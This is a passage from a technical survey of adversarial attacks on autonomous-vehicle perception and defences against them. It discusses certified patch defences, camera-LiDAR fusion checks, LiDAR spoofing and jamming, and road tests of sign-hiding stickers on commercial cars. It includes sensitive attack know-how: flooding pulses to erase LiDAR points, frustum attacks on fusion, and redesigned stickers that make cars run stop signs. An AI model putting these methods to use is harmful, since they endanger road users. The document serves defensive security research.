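This reasoning works if the network can still recognise the clean sign with any two masks on it, and that is the certification condition. The order of two masks doesn't matter, and using the same mask twice is the same as using it once. So 36 masks give 36 single-mask images and 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs, or 666 images to check. If the network classifies all 666 correctly, no patch up to the estimated size can make the complete system wrong:

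- The 36 answers can't all agree on a wrong class, because one mask covers the patch and gives the right one.
- A wrong dissenting answer can't survive, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right class.
- The system can't fall back on a wrong majority, because the right answer would be a dissenter, and it would survive the second round.

The check uses clean, labelled images and needs no attack. An image gets no certificate if the network gets even one of the 666 wrong, even if no patch could exploit that failure. To help the network pass, Xiang and colleagues trained it on images with two large random squares missing.

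### Accuracy and running time of the certified classifiers

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet against one square patch placed anywhere in the image and covering 1%, 2% or 3% of it. Clean accuracy is for the 2% setting. BagCert is another method that uses small windows. De-randomised smoothing classifies small pieces of the image and takes a vote, and unlike randomised smoothing, it adds no noise.

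| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 672 ms |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% | 44 ms |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 27.8% | 22.7% | 18.0% | 14 ms |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 4,740 ms |

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was higher than the clean accuracy of every earlier method, and its clean accuracy was only about one point below that of the same network without a defence. Much of the improvement came from PatchCleanser's ability to work with a modern network. These results date from 2021, so newer methods may be more accurate.

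Processing the masked copies took 672 milliseconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels more than nine metres. Using fewer masks reduced the time to 79 milliseconds, but each mask then had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell from 62% to 44%. Several processors can share the work, since the masked copies are independent.

An attacker can also make the defence slower. A clean image usually needs only the first 36 classifications, but every answer that differs from the majority adds 36 more. If all 36 answers differed, the system would run 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 classifications, which could take about 24 seconds at the measured speed. Xiang and colleagues describe an alternative second round in which computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, with the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy. This version probably suits a vehicle better, because a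 vehicle needs a fixed limit on delay.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose scoring defences for autonomous systems on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and resource use. PatchCleanser with 36 masks would score poorly on real-time capability and resource use, however good its certificates are.

### What a certificate for a detector guarantees

A classifier's certificate covers one label for the whole image. A street scene contains many objects, and a patch might hide one pedestrian but not another, so a detector needs a certificate for each object. The usual measure is certified recall, the share of real objects that the detector will provably find despite any patch within the stated limits.

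*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) develops such a proof for any ordinary detector. Its software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs the detector, then does the same with the other side, which gives 120 masked images. Unless a patch is very large, it lies wholly on one side of some line, whatever its shape, so the defender doesn't have to estimate its size in advance.

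Most objects then appear several times, as whole or partial boxes. The software drops any partial box that lies more than 60% inside a same-class box from the original image. It then merges similar remaining boxes and adds them to the output.

An attacker can influence what the software drops in this last step by manipulating the original boxes, but the proof accounts for this. Suppose a pedestrian's true box contains 5,000 pixels, and a masked image without the patch yields a box of 2,500 pixels inside it. The software drops this smaller box only if an original box covers at least 60% of it, or 1,500 pixels. Whatever the attacker does, the output therefore includes a "pedestrian" box that covers at least 30% of the pedestrian's true box.

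The main results use a weaker criterion than that. An object counts as certified if the system always returns a box of the right class that covers even a small part of it, so a box around the entire image would qualify. This establishes that a pedestrian is present, but a planner also needs the pedestrian's location.

The table gives certified recall against one square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC is a photo dataset with 20 object classes. A patch is "far" if it is more than 10% of the image's width and height away from the object, "over" if it overlaps the object's box, and "close" otherwise.

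| Detector and photographs | Precision, undefended | Precision, ObjectSeeker | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, VOC | 93.9% | 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 69.6% | 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

An attacker who can put the patch anywhere will put it over the object, so the last column applies to stickers on signs. The "far" column applies to an attacker who can reach a wall beside the road but not the sign. Against that attacker, a stricter version of the method guaranteed a box with at least 50% overlap for 48% of VOC objects and 38% of COCO objects with YOLOR.

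DetectorGuard was the only earlier method with a proof against hiding patches. Also tested with YOLOR, it certified 12.0% of VOC objects and 3.0% of COCO objects against a patch over the object. It raises an alarm instead of recovering the object, and it raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean VOC images. Xiang and colleagues also tested ObjectSeeker on KITTI's street scenes and report large gains over DetectorGuard on all three datasets.

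ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times on each image. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, it processed each VOC photograph in 40 milliseconds. DetectorGuard gives better protection when the available computation is less than 20 times what the ordinary detector uses.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only hiding attacks. The method keeps every box that the detector finds in the original image, so if a poster makes the detector report a nonexistent pedestrian, that false detection remains. Segment and Complete can help in this case because removing the poster also removes the false detection.

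### Testing the assumptions on a road

Both certified methods cover only one patch unless the defender changes the masks. To cover two, PatchCleanser masks two places at once, and its certificate then requires the classifier to be correct under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 basic masks, this raises the number of masked versions to check for each image from 666 to 66,711. Three patches would require about 2.4 million. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch that covered 2%.

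ObjectSeeker's certified recall fell to 5.1% on 200 VOC images when two patches of 0.5% each were placed over the object. Even that figure is not fully proven, because the researchers checked only a small sample of the possible pairs of patch positions.

PatchCleanser's certificate is void if the real patch's size or shape keeps it from fitting under a mask. Allowing for any rectangle that covers up to 1% of the picture, including long thin strips, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8% in the same 500-image test. Certified accuracy also falls as patches grow, to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image and 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide.

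Image processing can also enlarge a patch. JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so a patch 32 pixels wide can alter a region 40 pixels wide. The defender should base the mask size on the altered region that reaches the network, and add a margin.

PatchCleanser would often fail to certify a speed limit sign, because the sign's meaning can depend on a detail small enough for one mask to hide. Suppose a sticker 20 centimetres wide is on a sign 75 centimetres wide, and a classifier receives a close crop of the sign scaled to 224 pixels. The sticker is 60 pixels wide in the crop, and PatchCleanser's square masks must be 87 pixels wide, or 29 centimetres on the sign. A stop sign may still be recognisable by its colour and outline with two such squares missing. But one square can hide the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8, and then no network can tell a 30 km/h limit from an 80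 km/h limit. The sign should fail certification in that case, since a sticker in the same place could destroy the same information.

As a car approaches the sign, the sticker fills the same share of that crop. In the full camera frame, using the camera from the earlier sign example, it grows from 4 pixels wide at 50 metres to 20 at 10 metres and 40 at 5 metres. A defender who masks the full frame has to allow for the largest of these widths. Cropping avoids this problem only if the detector has already found the sign.

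ObjectSeeker doesn't need to be given the patch size, but one of its lines must separate the sticker from the rest of the sign. At the default setting of 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines, a frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels has horizontal lines 35 pixels apart and vertical lines 62 pixels apart. The sign is 35 pixels high at about 21 metres. Beyond that distance, it can fall between the lines, so every mask that covers the sticker also covers the whole sign. A vehicle at 50 km/h needs about 39 metres for a gentle stop, so the guarantee might not apply until the vehicle is too close to stop gently.

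With 71 lines in each direction, some line would cross the sign at 50 metres, but the detector would have to run on 284 masked images and recognise a sign from a few rows of pixels. On VOC, Xiang and colleagues found little benefit from using more than 30 lines. That finding may not hold for driving, because objects in VOC photographs are usually much larger in the frame than a distant sign.

No masking method can recover a sign when a patch, such as a poster, covers all of it. ObjectSeeker's threat model excludes this case on the grounds that a person couldn't see the object either. The exclusion matters because small objects are easy to cover. A patch that takes up 1% of the same camera frame is 144 pixels wide, enough to cover the entire sign until the car is about 5 metres away. In the test photographs, 9.7% of VOC objects and 47.2% of COCO objects were smaller than a 1% patch, which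 partly explains the low recall in the last column of the table. For signs, certified recall would be easier to interpret if testers limited the patch to a share of the sign's surface instead of a share of the frame.

Removing a suspected patch can also remove something real. The largest square on Segment and Complete's list for COCO is 125 pixels wide, which on the example camera is enough to cover a 1.7-metre-tall pedestrian at any distance beyond 14 metres. If the segmentation network mistook a patterned coat for a patch, the mask would hide the wearer from the detector. An attacker might cause this deliberately by placing a harmless-looking pattern beside a crossing. The unchanged precision on clean COCO images suggests that such mistakes are rare there, but an average over 80 classes could conceal a loss that affects only distant pedestrians. ObjectSeeker avoids this failure because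 it always keeps the detections from the unmasked image.

The published tests on ImageNet, VOC and COCO vary the size, shape and number of patches, one image at a time. They give the attacker more freedom than a real road would, since the patch can use any pixel values, including colours that no printer can produce or that would fade in poor light. But they also make defence easier by assuming that nothing outside the patch changes. A sticker that throws glare across the lens, or a projector that lights up half the scene, breaks that assumption.

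## Cross-checking sensors and successive frames

A vehicle with several sensors can compare their detections, and it can compare each frame with the one before. A projected image may fool the camera while the LiDAR data shows an empty road, and a false object may move in a way no real one could. These comparisons can expose attacks that a single image would not, unless the attacker can make the attack consistent across sensors and frames.

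### Early and late fusion

Early fusion combines the data before the system detects anything. Software uses the sensors' known positions and angles, called their calibration, to project each LiDAR point into the camera image. One network then processes colours and distances together. Khan and colleagues note that this needs precise calibration and a lot of computation.

Late fusion combines finished detections. The camera network and the LiDAR network each produce a list of boxes, and software projects the LiDAR boxes into the image to match the two lists. Two boxes match if their overlap, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold.

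For example, a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 20 metres away appears 25 pixels wide to a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the LiDAR box is 5 pixels to one side, the overlap is 20/30, or 67%. At 10 pixels, the overlap falls to 15/35, or 43%, which is below a 50% matching threshold. Ten pixels correspond to an angle of about 0.6°, so a slightly bent sensor bracket can cause the same disagreement as an attack.

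*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that late fusion can follow hand-written rules, which engineers can inspect and add safety checks to. A trained network can combine the sensors' data more deeply and may be more accurate, but it may not show where the sensors disagreed. To raise an alarm when they disagree, a team therefore needs separate detections from each sensor, even if the vehicle drives on the output of early fusion.

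### What a comparison can reveal

Comparing sensors can expose a poster of a pedestrian, because the LiDAR measures a flat surface. It can also expose a covering that turns the camera's view by 20°. The covering shifts the image of an object straight ahead by 364 pixels, so nearly all the matches between the sensors fail at once.

Comparing successive frames can show whether an object's apparent motion is physically plausible. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between LiDAR scans taken a tenth of a second apart. A car that seems to jump 10 metres in that time would have to be moving at 360 km/h.

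Other checks rely on physical constraints. A solid car blocks laser pulses, so if many pulses pass through a supposed car and return from the road behind it, the car probably isn't real. The vehicle's position calculated from LiDAR data must also be consistent with the acceleration and turning measured by its inertial sensors.

Every check needs a tolerance for noise, calibration errors and unusual objects. Lidar pulses pass through a car's windows, for instance. An attacker who knows the tolerance can try to stay within it.

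### When only the camera detects a pedestrian

Suppose a shuttle is travelling at 50 km/h when its camera detects a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and its LiDAR detects nothing. The pedestrian may be real. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) points out that a LiDAR treats a missing return as an absence of objects, even if the material absorbed the light. An attacker may also have removed the pedestrian's points from the LiDAR data. Alternatively, the camera may have detected a poster or a projected image.

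| Policy | The pedestrian is real | The pedestrian is false |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the camera | The shuttle stops in time | It brakes for nothing |
| Trust the LiDAR | It hits the pedestrian | It correctly drives on |
| Brake at any disagreement | It stops in time | It brakes for nothing |

The first and third policies give the same results here, but they differ when only the LiDAR detects an object. A shuttle that brakes at any disagreement also brakes for false LiDAR points, so an attacker can stop it by fooling either sensor. Kim and Kaur warn that emergency braking for a false object may injure passengers.

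Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than stopping unnecessarily. If it counts as 1,000 times worse, the shuttle should brake whenever the probability that the pedestrian is real exceeds about 0.1%. Missing LiDAR points alone rarely justify the required confidence of about 99.9% that the road is clear.

Waiting for the sensors to agree is also risky. With a reaction time of half a second, the shuttle can stop within 40 metres by braking at 3 m/s². If it waits one more second for evidence, it has to brake at 5 m/s². If it waits two more seconds, it has to brake at 18 m/s², roughly twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road.

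A better policy is to start braking gently at once and keep checking. After one second at 3 m/s², the shuttle has slowed from 50 to 39 km/h. If the detection turns out to be false, the shuttle has lost only that much speed and stayed within the braking limit in the earlier example threat model. An attacker could still slow it repeatedly, but this is much less harmful than a collision or an emergency stop.

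### Whether redundancy gives security

If a camera and a LiDAR each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 cases. Cao and colleagues describe the security version of this argument, which is that as long as the attacker leaves one sensor alone, some fusion algorithm could use it to detect or prevent the attack.

The argument assumes that an attacker can't affect all the sensors at once. It also shows only that a suitable algorithm could exist, and the vehicle's own algorithm may not be able to identify which sensor is correct. When two sensors disagree, there is no majority. A third sensor can break the tie correctly if the attacker has fooled only one.

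Cao and colleagues tested the first assumption. They changed the shapes of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that both the camera network and the LiDAR network would miss them. Changing an object's shape changes both the pixels in the camera image and the positions of the LiDAR points. They assumed a white-box attacker and tested the fusion algorithms in two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI.

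The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time with three types of object, each placed digitally in 100 recorded street scenes. Objects designed for one fusion algorithm fooled another about 75% of the time, so an attacker may not need the exact model. In a simulator, a vehicle running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

The physical evidence is more limited. A printed object evaded a vehicle-mounted LiDAR in 107 of 108 frames, but Cao and colleagues tested the camera and LiDAR together only in a miniature setting, where the object evaded both at 85 to 90% of 20 randomly chosen positions. These results refute the assumption that sensors fail independently under attack, but they don't give a success rate for full-size objects on a road.

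The altered cone also shows a weakness in late-fusion alarms. If both networks miss an object, their lists agree and no alarm sounds. A check on the raw LiDAR points might still detect something solid in the lane, even if neither network can classify it.

Adding radar doesn't guarantee independence either. Guesmi and Shafique describe a type of object whose reflections fool cameras, LiDAR and radar.

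### Attacks on one sensor that defeat fusion

An attacker may not need to tamper with every sensor. Guesmi and Shafique describe an attack that deceived fusion models by changing only the LiDAR data and keeping the false data consistent with the camera image. Khan and colleagues identify this as the frustum attack. A frustum is the wedge of space that appears inside one box in the image.

A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. With the same camera as above, a car 1.8 metres wide and 30 metres away appears 60 pixels wide. If false LiDAR points place that car about 21 metres away, its projected box is about 85 pixels wide. If the smaller box lies inside the larger one, the overlap is (60/85)², or about 50%, so the boxes only just match. By the same calculation, an attacker who also removed the real points could make the car appear about 42 metres away, which might delay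 braking. A stricter threshold narrows the range of false distances that pass the check but rejects more correct matches.

Attacks on other single sensors have also disrupted fusion. Khan and colleagues list one by Cheng and others that targets only the camera, and one by Shen and others that uses false satellite-positioning signals against the fusion software that locates the vehicle. These results are a good reason to ask for a test of the particular fusion algorithm in use.

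### The simulated combined attack

Khan and colleagues proposed an attack that creates a false pedestrian in the camera and LiDAR data at the same place and time. Their attacker doesn't know the model's weights but roughly knows the calibration between the sensors, has a clear line of sight from 10 to 100 metres away, and can align the two signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds.

They simulated only the effects of such an attack, by pasting a picture of a real pedestrian into a recorded street scene and adding a cluster of artificial LiDAR points at the matching position. In the one scene they show, the detector gave the false pedestrian a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car farther away. They give no success rate over a larger set of scenes.

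Khan and colleagues state that the simulation leaves out the physical limits on light beams described earlier, the precise timing that false LiDAR points require, and the filters in automotive cameras that block most infrared light. They therefore claim only that fusion is vulnerable if an attacker can produce the simulated data.

Even that claim needs more support. They call the detector a fusion model but identify it as PointPillars, which they elsewhere list as processing LiDAR points. If the version they used takes only LiDAR data, the pasted picture had no effect on the result. Testing the picture alone, the points alone, and both together would settle this. The false data also closely resembled a real pedestrian in both sensors, so any working system should have detected one. The experiment illustrates the threat but gives little evidence about how easily an attacker could carry out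 the attack.

### Protection built into newer LiDARs

Many newer LiDARs have features that prevent interference between neighbouring units and also obstruct attackers. Random timing makes the next pulse hard to predict. Pulse fingerprinting gives the LiDAR's pulses a pattern, probably in the interval between two pulses, and the sensor rejects light without that pattern.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine first- and new-generation LiDARs. They could inject points in a chosen shape on only one, the VLP-16, a first-generation model used in most earlier studies. Features in the newer units stopped attacks that depend on predicting the pulses, which makes false objects much harder to create on them.

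Erasing real objects is easier. Sato and colleagues looked for an attack that would get past the new features and found one that floods the sensor with pulses. It needs no knowledge of the scan and could remove more than 5,000 points from a 10 × 10 metre area, enough to hide five cars. Fingerprinting still reduced its effect considerably.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) then adapted the attack to fingerprinting. They assumed an attacker who knew about this protection and partly knew the scan timing. On three commercial LiDARs, the adapted attack removed at least 96% of the points within an area 20° wide and 16° high.

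They also attacked a moving vehicle from the roadside, at speeds of up to 60 km/h. The original flooding attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, and the adapted version succeeded every time until the vehicle was 40 metres away. If the hidden object is beside the attacker and a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h takes half a second to react, the vehicle can stop in time by braking at 4.4 m/s² when the object reappears at 40 metres. At 20 metres it would need to brake at 11.9 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

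A vehicle running Autoware.ai also failed to detect an SUV-sized object in front of it. That removal test was less demanding because it was run at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road, with a first-generation LiDAR. The results at 60 km/h therefore show that the attack can reach a fast vehicle's sensor, but not that a complete system with newer LiDARs and working fusion would crash.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier research showing that none of the built-in features is enough to prevent missed pedestrians. A more complex fingerprint could help, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues explain that it requires more laser power, which eye-safety requirements restrict. Doubling the number of pulses doubles the power. Using more of that power for fingerprints also shortens the detection range.

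*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (October 2026) describes a chip designed for a stricter threat model. The attacker may know how the defence works and send pulses with any timing and intensity, but can't predict the random values the LiDAR generates for each shot. Relying on this secret is reasonable because taking one vehicle apart doesn't reveal the next value. But even if the LiDAR rejects the false pulses, they can still drown out the real echo from a pedestrian. The pedestrian is then missing from the data, and the LiDAR should at least warn the planner that it can't measure that part of the scene.

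### Checking position against motion

LiDAR attacks can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents such an attack and a defence, ISD-SLAM, which compares the position calculated from LiDAR data with an estimate from the inertial sensors. The defence suppressed sudden position errors, but its detection settings are hard to choose for a route the vehicle hasn't driven before.

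The attacker in these tests knew the LiDAR's scan pattern, but the attack doesn't appear to account for the inertial check. The tests therefore give little evidence of how well the check would detect an attacker who shifts the position slowly. The check has to allow for drift in the inertial estimates. An error of 0.05 m/s² in measured acceleration becomes a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds. If the tolerance is that wide, an attacker who shifts the position sideways by 0.1 metres a second stays well within it, yet moves the vehicle one metre in the same time, enough to take a 1.8-metre-wide car from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane over the line.

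### AD2: comparing cameras and frames

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, studied both the effect of camera attacks on driving and a detector for them. They first ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, where the driving system's outputs move the vehicle and so change what it senses next. The two systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, are end-to-end models that combine cameras with other sensors. The attacks changed only the camera images:

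- a blur that simulates the effect of sound on a camera's image stabiliser
- digital changes that add ghost objects, within a perturbation budget
- coloured strips that simulate electromagnetic interference.

The attacker couldn't query the driving systems or see their weights. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. The table shows selected scores.

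| Camera attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects (budget 8), every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
| Severe interference, every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Severe interference, every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

Blurring fewer than two frames a second still led to two collisions for Transfuser, even though its LiDAR data was intact. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to its safety controller. That controller also made Interfuser so cautious that it ran out of time even without an attack, which explains its score of 74.2.

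All the scores come from one simulated route 1,130 metres long, and runs vary by chance. The interference results are too irregular to rank the two systems. The blur results are more convincing because both systems did worse as the attack became more frequent.

The AD2 detector takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. One part of the network compares images across cameras, and another compares the current images with the previous ones. The detector labels the input as normal or as one of the three attacks. It needs no access to the driving model and takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics processor.

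Sahu and colleagues trained AD2 on recorded images from one route and tested it on another. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones. CyberDet, an earlier detector, was 98.1% accurate but flagged 2.5% of the normal samples. At 20 frames a second, that rate would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour.

Zero errors in 1,780 samples does not rule out frequent false alarms. Even if the samples were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 0.17% by the rule of three, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. The samples came from one short route, so they are not independent and the uncertainty is larger.

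The test attacks were also the same three types that AD2 had trained on. Sahu and colleagues also tried a method that learns only what normal images look like, and it separated the blurred images but not the other two attacks. AD2 may have learned to recognise blur and coloured strips rather than inconsistency in general. Its labels depend only on the current images, so a normal frame that follows an attacked one is labelled normal, even though the two are inconsistent.

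The attacker didn't know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that adapting the sound or interference to evade it would require very precise signals. This is plausible for those two attacks but doesn't apply to the digital one, where an attacker could account for the detector when computing the attack. They also tested the detector on recordings, separately from the driving tests, and left the vehicle's response to an alarm for future work, so it isn't known whether AD2 would have prevented any of the collisions.

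### Adaptive attacks and false alarms per hour

An attacker who knows about a consistency check has to fool the perception system without triggering the check. With the notation for physical attacks, where p is the physical change and c the conditions, the problem is

maximise the average over c of L(θ, S(p, c), y), over all p in P with D(p, c) ≤ τ.

Here D is the disagreement the check measures and τ is the alarm threshold. A test of the check should search for such changes directly and report the attack's success rate at the threshold the vehicle uses. Neither the AD2 results nor those for the inertial check give this rate. The adapted attack on pulse fingerprinting shows why such tests matter. Khan and colleagues list the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as one of the main gaps in the field.

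The research also lacks a figure for false alarms per hour of real driving. It can't be calculated from per-frame error rates alone, because errors occur in runs of consecutive frames. A glass shopfront may cause LiDAR errors in 40 frames in a row, which could produce 40 alarms or one, depending on how the software groups them. The figure also depends on how often the vehicle encounters glass, heavy rain, dark clothing and misaligned sensors, so a short simulated route can't provide it.

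The false-alarm rate is fairly simple to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a check raises fewer than one false alarm in 100 hours, a team needs about 300 hours of driving without a false alarm. One shuttle running ten hours a day would take a month. The team should record every disagreement, including those too brief to make the vehicle brake, and repeat the measurement after changing the sensors, the detector or the threshold.

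## Measuring whether a fooled model makes the vehicle unsafe

A detector that misses a stop sign in 60% of frames still finds it in the other 40%, and a car may need only a few of those frames to stop in time. The detector's error rate is therefore not enough to tell whether the car would run the sign. An attack can succeed at three levels:

- Against the model: the network gives a wrong output, such as missing the sign in one frame.
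- Against the perception system: after tracking and any other processing, the system still fails to report the sign to the driver or the planner in time.
- Against the vehicle: the car crosses the stop line, leaves its lane, hits something or brakes hard without cause.

Few researchers have traced attacks to the third level. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for papers from 2017 to January 2024 that linked an attack on a neural network to a failure of the whole vehicle. They read 50 candidates in full and kept 21, 18 about cars and three about drones. Most of the 21 used simulators, and only one reported a collision with a pedestrian. Because the review included only papers that reported a system-level failure, it can't show how often attacks fail to cause one. Jamshidiyan Tehrani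 and colleagues also found a lack of research on why some attacks don't cause system-level failures.

### Hidden stop signs that didn't change the drive

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between the first level and the third for attacks that hide stop signs. The researchers printed altered signs at full size, filmed them from the road from 45 to 4 metres away, and recorded how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of road. They then gave the same detection rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo, and standard steering and speed controllers.

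They tested five combinations of attack and detector. The detectors missed the sign between 5% and 71% of the time, averaged over all distances. The simulated car still stopped at the line in every run, with ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

The attacks worked mainly at distances where missing the sign made no difference. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. By the time the car had to brake, the tracker had already registered the sign.

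The highest figure, 71%, also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and in the five farthest ones the detector, YOLOv2, never found the unaltered sign either. In the four nearest stretches, it missed the altered sign 35% of the time and the unaltered one 24% of the time, so the attack added only about 11 percentage points there. A test should always report the miss rate without an attack at the same distances.

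Counting only stop-line violations misses attacks that delay detection enough to force an emergency stop. Stopping from 30 mph within 15 metres requires braking at about 6 m/s², twice the limit for a normal stop in the earlier example threat model. Such an attack counts as failed here because the car stops before the line, but a vehicle following closely might hit it from behind.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and tracker. The table compares the miss rates, averaged over all distances, and gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the line under the redesigned attack. The original attacks caused no violations at any of these speeds. A dash marks a speed they left out of this comparison, which covers only cases where the car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

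| Detector | Missed, original attack | Missed, redesigned attack | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The miss rate rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, while the violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 70%. The original attacks had failed to cause violations largely because their designers had not taken the vehicle into account.

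The original attack's success also depended on the settings of the other components. With Autoware.AI's tracker settings, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 50% of runs at 35 mph when the car braked at 3.4 m/s², and in none when it braked at 6 m/s². The redesigned attack caused violations in 90 to 100% of runs with every setting tested.

Existing attacks were also more harmful against pedestrians than against stop signs, so the zero for stop signs doesn't extend to every object. A published T-shirt pattern, tested without redesign, led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%.

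The simulator dropped each detection independently at random, with the measured probability. This simplification probably made the car look safer than it would be on a road. If a tracker forgets an object after six missed frames in a row and the detector misses 60% of frames, independent misses give any run of six frames a 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, chance of containing no detection. A real sticker that fools the detector at one angle and distance tends to keep fooling it for the next few frames, so long runs of misses are more common on a road than in this simulation.

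### Altered signs in front of four commercial cars

Academic detectors may differ greatly from the ones in commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four commercial vehicle models from 2023 and 2024 and tested them. They list five models that include the four they tested, but don't reveal which car gave which result.

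Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, which gives five functions to attack. Car 2 recognises both. Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and built each on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The six resulting attacks and five functions gave 30 combinations. RP2 is the sign-altering method that Chen and colleagues also used. SIB and FTE are named after the titles of the papers that introduced them.

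| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three attempts. One of those two combinations used RP2, the attack with the lowest published transfer rate, while FTE, the attack with the highest, never worked. Published transfer rates therefore poorly predicted which car functions an attack would fool.

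Poor reproduction of the attacks is unlikely to explain the failures. None of the three teams had released its code, but the reproductions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates on the models the attacks were designed for, and the reproduction of SIB did better than the original.

In these tests, an attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. A person drove the car past each sign, so the results measure the perception system and not how the vehicle would drive. The tests also covered only transfer attacks that hide a sign. Nobody tried to make the cars recognise a sign that wasn't there, and the attacker didn't know the cars' models or adjust the stickers after a failure.

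That last restriction makes the 6.67% a weak measure of security. A real attacker could rent the same car model, try several stickers in a car park and keep one that works. Two of the six attempts against Car 2's stop-sign function would have worked. For that attacker, the proportion of functions with at least one successful attack, which was one in five, matters more than the average over all combinations.

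The low driving speed probably also made the attacks look weaker. For safety, Wang, Xie and colleagues drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so it has five times as long to get one clear view of the sign.

Each combination also had only three attempts. An attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, with 95% confidence. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that more attempts would change little, since each approach already gives the car many chances to detect the sign. They estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is hard to accept because it counts the full sales of five brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands.

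### How remembered signs change the odds

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the attacks failed partly because the cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, they placed a sign in view of a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present in every trial. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds. These cars appear to store the sign with its position and clear it only after passing that position, which Wang, Xie and colleagues call spatial memorisation.

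The three cars that recognise speed limits display a new limit only as they pass the sign, by which time the camera can no longer see it. This makes sense for drivers because a speed limit applies from the sign onwards.

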